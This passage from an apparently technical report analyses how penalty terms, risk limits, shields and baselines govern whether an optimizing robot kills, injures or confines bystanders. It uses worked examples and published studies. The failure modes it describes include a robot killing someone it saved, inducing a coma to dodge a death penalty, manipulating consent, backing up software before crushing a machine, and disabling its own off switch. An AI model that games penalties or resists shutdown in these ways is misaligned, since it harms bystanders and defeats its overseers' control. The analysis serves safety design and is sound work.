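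The required penalty can be very large for an agent that discounts heavily. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that a sufficient penalty exists under its assumptions, but finds that this penalty grows exponentially with the time before the failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows how to estimate the penalty. An agent that stays safe forever receives a total discounted reward of at least r_min / (1 − γ), where r_min is its lowest possible reward for a step. The penalty has to make every unsafe plan worth less than that.

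For an invented example, suppose the robot's rewards lie between −1 and 1 a step, and a reckless plan earns 1 a step for H steps before it kills someone. After that, the robot receives −C at every step. The safe alternative is worth at least −1 / (1 − γ), so the penalty is sure to deter the plan only if

C > 2/γᴴ − 1

With γ at 0.9, C must exceed about 4.7 if the death comes after ten steps and about 387 if it comes after fifty.

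### Limiting the probability of a removal

A designer can avoid guessing how large the penalty for removal must be by setting a limit on removal that no amount of reward can offset. A constrained Markov decision process does this by tracking each kind of cost separately from reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the agent's problem as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within set limits.

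The usual limit applies to a total cost added up over time. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend a training method to limits on a probability:

P(s₀, s₁, …, s_T are all safe) ≥ 1 − δ

Here T is the last step considered and δ is the largest acceptable chance of failure. If we call a state safe when everyone on the baseline list is still present, the constraint limits the chance that the robot removes anyone. In the cabinet example, with δ set to one in a million, the robot may not deliberately roll over Bo, however many people the alternative would disturb.

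Mestres and colleagues note that limiting the expected total cost isn't equivalent to limiting the chance of any violation. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step at which somebody is missing, in a task of a hundred steps. A policy with a 50% chance of killing Bo at the last step has an expected cost of 0.5. A policy with a 1% chance of killing him at the first step has an expected cost of 1. A limit of 0.5 on the expected total would accept the first policy and reject the second, even though the first is fifty times as likely to kill him. Charging 1 once for each death avoids this, because the expected total is then the expected number of deaths, and keeping that below δ also keeps the chance of any death below δ.

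Krakovna and colleagues found constraints too inflexible as a general guard against side effects. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, however large the reward. But they add that constraints work well if we know exactly what the agent must avoid. We can specify the removal of a listed bystander much more exactly than side effects in general, so their objection has less force here.

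A limit on risk doesn't replace the repaired penalty, because an optimal policy may use up all the risk the limit allows. According to the 2025 survey, the best policy sometimes has to choose randomly between actions to meet a limit exactly. In the corridor, under the old penalty that skipped the dead, waiting lost the robot 3 units and killing Bo lost it 2. If the designer keeps that penalty and sets δ at 1%, the best policy is to wait 99% of the time and kill Bo on purpose 1% of the time, for an average loss of 2.99. The designer probably meant the 1% to cover accidents. Under the repaired penalty, with an imputed value of −20 and β at 1, killing Bo loses the robot 32 units, so it always waits.

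Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They give an example in which no penalty leads to the solution of the constrained problem. A penalty below a certain size has no effect, and a larger one makes the solution overshoot the requirement. The robot's behavior in the corridor changes just as abruptly. Under the old penalty, an extra charge below 1 makes the robot kill Bo every time, and a charge above 1 makes it never kill him. Overshooting is acceptable here because the designer would like the robot never to kill anyone.

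Their argument about accountability seems stronger to me in this case. An inspector can test whether deaths stay within a limit of one in a million tasks, and raising that limit to one in a thousand plainly relaxes the protection. Lowering an imputed charge from 30 to 20 also relaxes it, but can look like routine tuning.

One way to train an agent under a limit is to adjust the penalty automatically. The designer chooses the limit, δ, on the probability of removal. After each round of training, the program compares the measured probability with δ. It raises a multiplier on the penalty if the probability is too high and lowers it if the probability is below the limit. The survey describes the final multiplier as the penalty for violating the constraint.

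Measuring a small probability takes many trials. Under Mestres and colleagues' formula, estimating the probability of removal to within one percentage point, with at most a 5% chance of error at each update, would take nearly 90,000 simulated runs per update, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point would take nearly nine million. They trained a humanoid robot and a small drone with their method, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions, but they say that some assumptions of their proofs didn't hold in those experiments.

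A limit that stops at step T also fails to penalize the slow poison if it kills Bo at step T + 1. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a fixed horizon too. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead limits the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so a death after fifty steps counts as much as one after five. Everyone dies eventually, so a designer who used this limit would have to label only the deaths that the robot causes as unsafe.

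The method uses a shield, a program that restricts which actions the agent can take both during and after training. The agent must divide a risk allowance among the possible next states. With an allowance of 2% and an equal chance of entering either of two corridors, it could plan for a 4% risk in one and none in the other, because the average is still 2%. The guarantee holds only if the designer already knows how the agent's actions affect safety.

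### When every option carries some risk

A limit of zero would be simplest, but often no policy can meet it. Suppose Bo is a hospital patient whom a robot has to move to another ward. Leaving him where he is until a nurse arrives carries a risk too:

| Option | Chance that Bo dies | Task reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a nurse | 2% | 50 |
| Slow route | 2.5% | 10 |
| Fast route | 6% | 0 |

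With a penalty of 30 for his death, the expected loss is 50.6 for waiting, 10.75 for the slow route and 1.8 for the fast route, so the robot takes the fast route. It would take the slow route only if the penalty exceeded about 286, and would wait only if it exceeded 8,000.

With a limit of 1%, the robot has no permitted option. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues first check for this by calculating the lowest risk any policy could achieve. If that is above the limit, the problem has no solution, and the designer has to accept more risk or give the robot a different job.

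Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action against the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is now a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strict the shield is. At 1 it permits only the safest actions, and at 0 it permits everything. At 0.5 the robot may take up to twice the lowest risk, which here is 4%, so it takes the slow route. The safest action always stays available, so the robot never runs out of options. But a relative rule can permit a great deal of danger. If the safest action had a 30% chance of killing Bo, the shield would allow one with a 60% chance.

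Kolobov and colleagues considered an infinite D, using the example of climbers on Mount Everest who value their own lives infinitely. Every route up the mountain carries some risk of death, so every route has an infinite expected cost, and comparing expected costs no longer helps the climbers choose. Kolobov and colleagues therefore rank policies by the chance of avoiding a dead end and use the other costs only to break ties. Under this rule the hospital robot waits for the nurse, but it would also give up any amount of task reward for the smallest reduction in risk.

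These rules also need to cover what the robot should do after somebody has died. Mestres and colleagues' limit applies to the chance that every state is safe. Once the robot has accidentally killed Bo, that run has failed, and killing Ana and Cy as well wouldn't change that. The relative shield stops working then too, because every action has a risk of 1 and the shield permits them all. A separate limit for each bystander would keep protecting Ana and Cy, and Mestres and colleagues say that their results extend to several constraints.

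In *FAITH* (2026), an agent that can no longer avoid a violation stops pursuing its task reward and minimizes the worst level of harm it will reach. If the designer measures harm by the number of people the robot has removed, a robot that has killed Bo still has a reason to keep Ana and Cy alive.

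## Which disappearances should the acting agent answer for?

Bo can die during the robot's task for reasons unrelated to the robot. He can also fall into a coma or go home. The designer has to decide which of these events should add to the robot's penalty, and the choice of baseline largely determines the answer. The calculations below are again this report's own. They assume that Bo's ordinary life is worth 1 a step and the discount factor is 0.9, so his life has a value of 10. Death has the neutral value of 0 unless stated otherwise.

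### Deaths from other causes

With the starting state as the baseline, the robot incurs a penalty for every death that happens before its task ends. If Bo has a fatal heart attack halfway through the delivery, his value falls from 10 to 0 and the penalty is 10. A penalty the robot can't avoid doesn't affect its choices. But suppose Bo is dying and has refused an operation that would save him. If the robot operates on him by force, and the ordeal lowers his value by 3, its penalty is 3 instead of 10.

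The penalty gives the robot an interference incentive, a reason to stop events it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues' paper on future tasks gives a formal test for this. The designer sets the task reward to zero, so only the penalty matters, and checks whether any policy does better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Here an idle robot loses 10 and a robot that operates by force loses 3, so the starting-state baseline fails the test.

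Some interference would be welcome, such as saving lives, but the same incentive can also favor killing. Suppose Cy is about to open a noisy bar that will lower Ana's and Bo's values by 6 each. The robot's penalty will be 12 if it lets him, and 10 if it kills him first.

The published experiments tested interference with a meal and a delivery, not with a death. In the Sushi environment of Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without taking the dish off the belt. Agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty took the dish off when the baseline was the starting state, but left it alone with either inaction baseline. A cruder penalty, which measures only how easily the agent can return to the baseline state, caused no interference even when the baseline was the starting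 state. The agent couldn't return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum, like the penalty for a heart attack that the robot can't prevent.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar test with a pallet moving towards a person. The agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, but the agents with inaction baselines did not.

An agent-indexed penalty with inaction as the baseline passes the formal test in any world without chance. If the robot stays idle, the outcome matches the baseline, so the penalty is 0. The penalty can't be negative, so no other policy can have a lower penalty.

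Random events can bring the incentive back. Suppose Bo has a 10% chance of a fatal heart attack, so his value averages 9 over the simulated futures in which the robot is idle. If the robot stays idle and Bo dies, the program compares his value of 0 with the average of 9 and assigns a penalty of 9. If he lives, the penalty is 0. The expected penalty for staying idle is therefore 0.9, which the robot can avoid by preventing the attack. Krakovna and colleagues discuss the same problem with a visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten. They would compare each outcome with a baseline in which the same chance events occur, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

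### Killing someone the robot has saved

Inaction from the start has a different weakness because it lets the robot harm someone it has saved without penalty. Suppose Bo collapses, and the robot earns its reward by restarting his heart. If the robot had done nothing since the start, Bo would be dead, so his baseline value stays at 0 for the rest of the task. The robot can then kill him for a penalty of 0 − 0 = 0. It can also break his wrist without penalty, because his value of 4 would still be above his baseline of 0.

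After rescuing Bo, the robot gains by killing him only if the penalty counts differences in both directions. Bo being alive is then a deviation of 10 at every step, so killing him with fifteen steps left avoids a total penalty of 150 before discounting. If the designer has lowered the value of death to −20 to protect people better, the deviation is 30 a step, and killing him avoids three times as much penalty.

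This is offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues tested for with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode then continued until it reached 20 steps. With inaction from the start as the baseline, every penalty on changes in both directions led the agent to put the vase back, and the vase broke. Penalties on decreases alone gave mixed results. Under relative reachability without discounting, the agent left the vase off the belt, because it could always put it back and so had not lost access to any state. With discounting, taking longer to reach a state also counts as a loss, and the agent put the vase back.

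Turner and colleagues found the same pattern. Their relative-reachability and attainable-utility agents both returned the vase to the belt when the baseline was inaction from the start. The attainable-utility agent with the stepwise baseline didn't return it, and was the only one of their seven agents to pass all five tests, which included the pacing person and the pallet.

The stepwise baseline protects Bo too. Once he is on his feet, the program compares each action with what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. He is alive in that future, so killing him counts as a loss of 10.

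### Slow poison

The stepwise baseline can miss a slow death, just as it can miss a vase that takes time to fall. Suppose the robot poisons Bo's coffee so that he will die five steps later, and the program estimates his value from his visible condition. One step later, he looks well whether or not the robot poisoned the coffee. By the time he dies, the baseline already includes his death, so the penalty is 0 throughout.

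Inaction rollouts, the pairs of simulated idle futures described earlier, catch the poison at the moment the robot pours it. In one future, Bo's visible value is 10 for five steps and 0 afterwards. In the other, it stays at 10. With the weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues use, his rollout values are

- with the poison: 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 4.1
- without it: 10

The loss is therefore 5.9, the same as if the program had known about the poison when it estimated his value.

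Whether a delayed death counts as a loss depends on the length of the rollout. Turner and colleagues simulated idleness up to the ninth time step and compared the two futures only at that step. At the start of a task, their method would count the five-step poison as a loss of 10, because Bo is dead by the ninth step. It would count a poison that took twelve steps as 0. The weighted average never drops to zero, but it would count the twelve-step poison as a loss of only 2.8.

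Rollouts also prevent the penalty from being too small when the baseline lets the robot resume its plan after one idle step. Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with an agent that can disable its own off switch. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so comparing acting now with waiting once shows a difference of only 1. Comparing disablement with an actual shutdown shows a difference of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Similarly, suppose the program learned Bo's value from episodes in which the robot idled for one step, then returned to its plan and killed him. His baseline value would be 1, for one more step of life, so killing him now would count as a loss of only 1. If the robot instead stayed idle throughout the simulated future, the loss would be 10.

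Rollouts still don't give the robot a reason to provide an antidote. Suppose it has to open a gas valve to do its job, and the gas will kill Bo, who is asleep next door, in five steps unless the robot closes the valve again. The robot incurs the penalty of 5.9 when it opens the valve. After that, Bo dies in every idle future, so closing the valve doesn't reduce the penalty and leaving it open doesn't increase it. If closing it takes any effort, the robot leaves it open. Krakovna and colleagues make this point with an agent that opens a door to leave the house and doesn't shut it, and the wind knocks over a vase. For this reason they recommend a baseline of inaction from the start, although their earlier paper on stepwise relative reachability favored the stepwise baseline.

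They argue that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of its task. The agent should close the door it opened, since leaving it open wasn't part of the task, but it should leave the vase where it is, since rescuing it was. They suggest building this distinction into the task reward by rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. Similarly, a robot rewarded at every step while Bo is alive wouldn't kill him after saving him. But this works only if saving him was the task. A delivery robot that happened to push him out of the way of a truck wouldn't be rewarded for keeping him alive.

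A designer might instead keep the stepwise baseline and refund part of the penalty when the robot undoes its own harm. Closing the valve one step later would refund up to 5.9, which is worth 5.3 to the robot when it opens the valve, so the robot couldn't gain by opening and closing valves. Saving Bo from a heart attack would earn no refund, because the robot never incurred a penalty for the attack. The rule is untested, and it requires the program to work out which harms the robot caused.

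### Deaths that come about through other people

Other people's reactions make it harder to decide which disappearances the agent should answer for. The essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a dilemma. If an agent's penalty includes the effects of what others do, the agent has a reason to stop them from acting, but if the penalty leaves those effects out, it has a reason to get others to do what it would be penalized for doing itself.

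Cy's noisy bar is an example of the first problem. For the second, suppose the robot wants Bo out of the corridor, so it falsely tells Cy that Bo has robbed him, and Cy kills Bo. A program that treats Cy's conduct as fixed, or as Cy's own responsibility, does not penalize the robot for Bo's death.

Rollouts that simulate Cy's reaction do penalize the lie, since Bo dies only in the future where the robot lies. But they would penalize the robot equally for telling Cy a truth that led him to kill Bo, or for serving Cy a coffee that delayed him just enough to hit Bo with his car. To distinguish these cases, a designer needs some account of deception and foresight as well as a baseline.

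### Victims with little time left

Suppose Bo is terminally ill and has two steps to live. His baseline value is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so killing him is a loss of 1.9. The robot would choose that over shoving Ana, which is a loss of 6. If a falling beam is about to kill Bo within the same step, his baseline value is 0, so the penalty for killing him first is also 0. On the deprivation account, he does lose little, but few people would consider the killing minor.

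With the stepwise baseline, the robot's own work can put healthy people in this position. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. If the crash would kill Bo, a passenger, his baseline value is close to 0 at every step of the journey, so the robot can kill him almost without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that suits every task.

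Philosophers call this the problem of preemption, in which one cause acts before another can produce the same result. In an example by Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. If an event harms someone only when he would have been better off without it, the heart attack didn't harm Batman.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm by two main conditions. First, the outcome must be worse for the person than a default level of utility, which the modeler must choose and justify. Second, the event, rather than some alternative, must have caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, we replace the event with the alternative while keeping some other facts as they were. If the outcome changes, the event was a cause.

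For Batman, the model has three rules:

- His heart stops if he has a heart attack.
- The cannonball kills him if it hits him while his heart is still beating.
- He dies if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him.

The ball didn't kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the ball didn't kill him and take away the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is that he is alive, it harmed him.

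Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. The camp may belong to rebels who are about to kill everyone in a nearby refugee camp, or it may be the refugee camp itself. The drone bombs it and kills the refugees. The rebels would have killed them anyway, but Beckers and colleagues think the drone clearly harmed them.

Their definition also deals with injuries that prevent something worse. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and its passenger is injured, but less severely than he would have been in the collision. This counts as harm, but not as "strict harm", which requires that the alternative would have been no worse for him. Killing Bo just before the beam falls is strict harm, since he would have been no worse off under the beam. A designer who penalized only strict harm could therefore let the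 robot break Bo's arm while saving his life, but still penalize it for killing him when he was about to die anyway.

Beckers and colleagues measure the harm by comparing the actual outcome with the best outcome that any of these tests produces, capped at the default. If the default for Bo is 10, killing him just before the beam falls is a loss of 10. Killing him when he has two steps to live is also a loss of 10, because we can hold fixed the fact that the illness didn't kill him.

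### Measuring harm along one path

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object that this definition counts some harmless choices as harmful. In their example, an officer could swim out to a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had tried. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so by the definition the officer harmed the soldier. A robot with this penalty would have a reason to attempt hopeless rescues.

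Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action instead of a default utility. Harm is how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, or zero if the person would have been no better off. This resembles a loss term, except that it compares each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under the same chance events.

That difference matters for risky treatments. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either drug, 80% survive. If survival is worth 10, the average value rises from 5 to 8 with both drugs, so a penalty on averages is 0. But the second drug kills a fifth of the patients who would have recovered without it, which is 10% of all patients, so its expected loss is 1. The first drug kills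 nobody, so its expected loss is 0.

Richens and colleagues illustrate preemption with a theft. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Suppose having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them 0. If Alice hadn't stolen them, Eve would have, so the total harm is 0 − 0 = 0. But Alice's theft affects Bob in two ways, by taking his clubs and by stopping Eve. To measure the direct harm, Richens and colleagues exclude the second effect by holding Eve to what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs if Alice doesn't steal them, so the direct harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

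Richens and colleagues don't think direct harm is always the right measure. In another case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. With survival worth 2, a quick death 1 and death by torture 0, the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1 and the total harm is 0. Richens and colleagues consider total harm the relevant measure here, although a theft that prevents a larger theft has the same causal structure and seems harmful. Beckers and colleagues complain that the freedom to choose paths lets a modeler tailor the result.

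A designer has to choose a measure before knowing which case the robot will face. For killings, direct harm seems safer. Total harm depends on a prediction of what would otherwise have happened to Bo, so if the robot wrongly predicts that he is doomed, killing him appears harmless. However, measuring direct harm also penalizes the robot for a merciful killing.

The default action also determines when the robot answers for doing nothing. Richens and colleagues contrast a passer-by, who has no duty to treat a patient, with a doctor whose guidelines require treatment. If both do nothing and the patient dies, the doctor has harmed him, while the passer-by has failed to benefit him. Similarly, if Bo depends on the robot for his insulin, its default action should be to give it to him. His death from a missed dose then counts as a loss of 10, whereas it would count as no loss if the default were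 to do nothing.

But defaults based on duty can excuse too much. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug, which causes a rare and terrible reaction in the patient. If prescribing that drug is also the default action, comparing the two shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no treatment. A designer could similarly compare the robot's actions with doing nothing, and its omissions with doing its duty.

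### When is a bystander gone?

After the designer decides which events the robot answers for, the program still has to recognize a removal. So far, a removal has meant any event after which a bystander no longer functions as an agent in the environment. That definition covers the ways software drops an agent from a list, but it is too broad for a penalty. When Bo goes home for the evening, he no longer functions as an agent in the building. If the program gives him the same −20 it gives the dead, holding the door open for him adds 30 to the penalty, so the robot scores better by locking him in.

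It helps to ask separately whether Bo is active and whether he is viable. A corpse is neither active nor viable. A frozen embryo isn't active, because its life processes have stopped, but it is viable, because they can start again if someone thaws it properly.

| What has happened | Active? | Viable? | What the bystander loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | No | No | The whole future |
| Coma with recovery | No | Yes | The time until waking |
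| Permanent coma | No | No, in the sense that matters here | The whole conscious future |
| Paralysis or a wrecked motor | Partly | Yes | Whatever the bystander can no longer do |
| Confinement | Yes | Yes | Most choices, while it lasts |
| Leaving by the door | Yes, elsewhere | Yes | Nothing |
| Switching off a machine that can restart | No | Yes | The time until the restart |

A body in a permanent coma may be biologically viable, since it can keep breathing. But a penalty built from Bo's value should depend on whether he can become conscious and act again.

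No yes-or-no test gives the right answer for every case in the table. If the program counts everyone who is inactive as gone, it treats anaesthetizing someone as killing them. If it counts only those who are no longer viable, the robot can keep Bo unconscious for years without the program counting him as gone. Neither test counts confinement as a disappearance, although someone locked in a cupboard for life has lost almost everything the penalty was meant to protect.

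### Stopping just short

An optimizing robot will look for a gap between the penalties on the two sides of such a test. Suppose Bo's value is 10 and death has a value of −20, so killing him is a loss of 30. Suppose also that the program scores anyone who might still recover by his expected future, with 0 if he never wakes. If the robot leaves Bo in a coma with a 1% chance of immediate recovery, his value is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and the loss is 9.9, about two thirds less than the loss for killing him. A limit on the probability of removal has the same gap, because Bo in a coma doesn't count as removed.

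The designer can close the gap by assigning Bo a value of −20 in the futures where he never wakes. With a 0.01 chance of recovery, his expected value is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−20) = −19.7, and the loss is 29.7. As the chance of recovery falls from 1 to 0, the loss rises smoothly from 0 to 30.

The length of the coma creates another gap. Suppose Bo is certain to wake, but only after some time. The table compares three ways of scoring the steps while he is unconscious:

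| Bo's condition | Death 0, coma 0 a step | Death −20, coma 0 a step | Death −20, coma −2 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious for 1 step | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unconscious for 10 steps | 6.5 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| Unconscious for 50 steps | 9.9 | 9.9 | 29.8 |
| Permanently unconscious | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Dead | 10 | 30 | 30 |

In the second column of losses, the penalty jumps from 10 to 30 between a permanent coma and death, so a robot that gains from Bo's absence will put him in a coma rather than kill him. The other two columns have no jump because each scores a step of unconsciousness the same as a step of death. With death at the neutral level, this needs no special rule. With death at −20, the designer has to enter −2 for every unconscious step, since −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20. The robot then incurs a penalty of nearly 20 for a ten-step anaesthetic, even if Bo asked for it. The benefit of a life-saving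 operation can outweigh this penalty, but a surgical robot would often leave minor complaints untreated.

Confinement and injury need the same treatment. If the program measures Bo's loss on a continuous scale, locking him in a room for an hour counts as a small loss, and locking him in a smaller room for longer counts as a larger one. The robot can still choose the least penalized way to get him out of the corridor, but it can no longer avoid a penalty by stopping just short of a legal definition of death.

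### Machines that can be restarted

Artificial bystanders are routinely paused. *Towards a New Impact Measure* models a deactivated agent as receiving no further observations and being unable to attain any utility, whatever its goal. This is a sensible model of a lasting shutdown, but a designer who applied it to every machine that is off would treat a robot vacuum cleaner on standby the same as a destroyed one.

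Scoring the vacuum's future avoids this. Suppose its value is 10 while it runs, and its owner switches it back on ten steps after it is paused. With a discount of 0.9 per step, its value while it is off is 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5, so pausing it counts as a loss of about 6.5. If the owner pauses it every night, that pause is also in the baseline, so it adds no penalty.

Backups make the test for existence easier to cheat. If the program counts the vacuum as present as long as a copy of its software exists somewhere, the robot can copy the software onto a memory stick, leave it in a drawer and crush the vacuum without penalty. The stored copy is viable, but it may never be active again. If there is a 5% chance that someone will install it on a new machine after ten steps, the value of its future is about 0.2, and the loss is 9.8. A backup therefore reduces the loss only to the extent that someone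 is likely to use it. Whether the restored machine would be the same bystander depends on how one settles the dispute between Parfit and McMahan about replicas.

The answer also depends on what the backup contains. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are enough to restart the model. They don't include its current conversation or the notes it made during a long task. Keeping the weights preserves the bystander if the bystander is the model, but if it is the particular agent that had been working with Ana for a month, deleting its notes may remove most of what made it distinct.

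Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model could still be run, but the commitment doesn't require Anthropic to run it. If the model has interests at all, its retirement could still count as a large loss on a scale that measures lost activity.

When copies run at the same time, it is unclear how many bystanders to count. Suppose ten identical vacuums work in ten homes. If the index set has one entry for all ten, the robot can destroy nine without penalty. If each copy has its own entry, deleting nine duplicates running side by side on a test bench adds 90 to the penalty, although nothing unique is lost. A designer could count only the loss of what was unique to each copy, such as its map of a particular home, plus the work that will now go undone.

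The choice of baseline matters for machines as well as people. If Cy decides to switch off the vacuum for good, a robot with the starting-state baseline incurs a penalty of 10, so it has a reason to stop Cy. With either inaction baseline, the robot incurs no penalty because the vacuum would have been off anyway, so it can leave the decision to Cy.

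## What goes wrong when removal counts as the worst possible harm?

A designer who never wants killing to count as the lesser harm can use the worst-harm rule, which gives every removal the robot causes the same penalty, D, however long or good the victim's life would have been. D is larger than the loss for anything the robot could do to a bystander while leaving them alive. The examples with Bo and the robot are again this report's own calculations.

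### The case for the rule

The rule makes killing worse than injuring without measuring anyone's welfare. The designer doesn't have to find the neutral level, decide whether Bo's life is worth 1 or −1 a step, or estimate how closely a newborn is connected with the adult it will become. But the designer still needs numbers for injuries, and an upper limit on them so that D is always larger.

The worst-harm rule also stops the robot from lowering its penalty by underestimating its victim's prospects. Suppose a hundred people in a building each have a true value of 10, but the program's estimates range from 4 to 16. On the deprivation account, with death valued at 0, a robot that can choose whom to kill will pick the person whose future the program has underestimated most. Its penalty is 4, less than the 6 for a shove. Under the worst-harm rule, the penalty is D whichever person it kills.

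People can often correct the rule's mistakes, too. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps Bo alive in pain worth −2 a step. A doctor who arrives after two steps, when Bo has lost 3.8, can still help him, whereas nobody could if the robot had wrongly killed him. But this argument assumes that a doctor comes, and if none ever does, Bo loses 20.

### Lives worse than death

The rule ranks every life above death, however bad the life is. Suppose a machine can keep Bo alive indefinitely in pain that no drug relieves. The robot incurs a penalty of D if it switches the machine off and no penalty if it leaves the machine on, whether the pain lasts a day or a thousand years.

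Surveys suggest many people would rank some of these lives below death. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) describes the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire health economists use to record a patient's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states, from 11111 (no problems) to 55555 (extreme problems of every kind). A value set converts each state into a number, with full health at 1 and death at 0, so a negative number means the state is worse than death.

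Economists usually get these numbers from a time trade-off. An interviewer asks you to choose between ten years in a bad state and a shorter time in full health, and varies the shorter time until you find the two equally good. If that happens at six years, the state is worth 0.6.

This question doesn't work if you would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state. The interviewer then puts ten healthy years in front of it, and asks you to compare those twenty years with x healthy years alone. If v is the value of the bad state, the two are equal when

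10 + 10v = x, so v = (x − 10)/10

If you would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid what follows, x is 4 and v is −0.6. The lowest possible answer is x = 0, which gives −1, so the interview can't record anything worse.

Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, used this method on 102 of the states. According to a short summary of the study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 1,200 adults each valued ten states, and the worst state, 55555, has a value of −0.567. At that value, ten healthy years followed by ten in state 55555 are worth about as much as 4.3 healthy years alone. NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

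The lowest value varies considerably between studies. An earlier value set for England, in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, went down only to −0.285. In it, 5.1% of health states fall below death, compared with over a third in the value set for the questionnaire's older, three-level version. If a designer had taken −0.285 as the lowest value for any life and given death the same value, some lives in the newer survey would fall below that number.

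Some economists doubt that death belongs on the scale. *Drop Dead*, a 2020 paper from the Office of Health Economics, argues that neither measurement theory nor cost-effectiveness analysis requires death to have a value relative to states of health. For example, a drug that raises a patient's score by 0.2 for ten years gains the equivalent of two healthy years, whatever value death has. This argument fits a design that scores injuries on one scale and penalizes removal separately. But a scale without death can't be used to identify patients for whom dying would be better.

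A defender of the rule can answer that the robot shouldn't be identifying them. The survey values summarize answers from a sample of the public, and Bo may want to keep living in state 55555. The robot can leave that decision to him and his doctors while it eases his pain.

A high penalty for death can stop an AI from easing Bo's pain. Suppose a painkiller would raise his value from −15 to 5 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing him. If the penalty for death, D, is 1,000,000, the expected penalty for giving the painkiller is 1,000, and the relief doesn't reduce it when only losses count. If death is instead set at the neutral level, Bo's expected value rises to about 5 and the penalty is 0.

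### When the bystander agrees to die

Doctors generally have to respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment, even if the patient will die without it. A robot with the starting-state baseline already had a reason to operate on Bo by force when he refused. If every death during the task now adds D, the robot will accept any injury to Bo with a smaller penalty than his death.

Either inaction baseline removes that incentive, but it makes the penalty for stopping treatment depend on the equipment. Suppose Bo asks the robot to stop his ventilator. If the ventilator runs by itself, he would live if the robot did nothing, so switching the ventilator off incurs D. If the robot has to pump the air by hand, he would die if it did nothing, so stopping incurs no penalty. Bo's request and death are the same in both cases. Assisted dying by injection always incurs D, because the robot has to act.

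A designer could waive the penalty when a bystander has validly consented, meaning that they understand what they are asking for and nobody has pressured them into it. But the robot could then kill without penalty if it can obtain that consent. In the corridor, waiting lost the robot 3 units and killing Bo took effort worth 2. If talking Bo into consenting takes effort worth less than 1 unit, the robot does best by getting his consent and then killing him. Raising D doesn't help, because the robot no longer incurs it.

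The program could instead check whether Bo would have consented if the robot had stayed idle. With the stepwise baseline, the robot could persuade him at one step and kill him at the next, when the baseline already includes his consent. The check therefore has to use inaction from the start of the task. But it would then also wrongly ignore consent that Bo gave after the robot truthfully told him his diagnosis. Someone other than the robot would have to examine such cases.

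The exemption changes nothing for a baby, a cat or an unconscious man who left no instructions, because none of them can consent. The robot still prefers endless pain to death for them.

### The price of a small risk

Whether the robot does anything useful depends on how much worse death is than other harms, and calling death the worst harm doesn't settle that. Suppose a delivery by road is worth 5 to the robot and has a one-in-100-million chance of killing a pedestrian.

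| Charge for a death | Expected charge for the trip | Largest risk accepted for this delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0000003 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 200 million |
| Infinite | Infinite | None |

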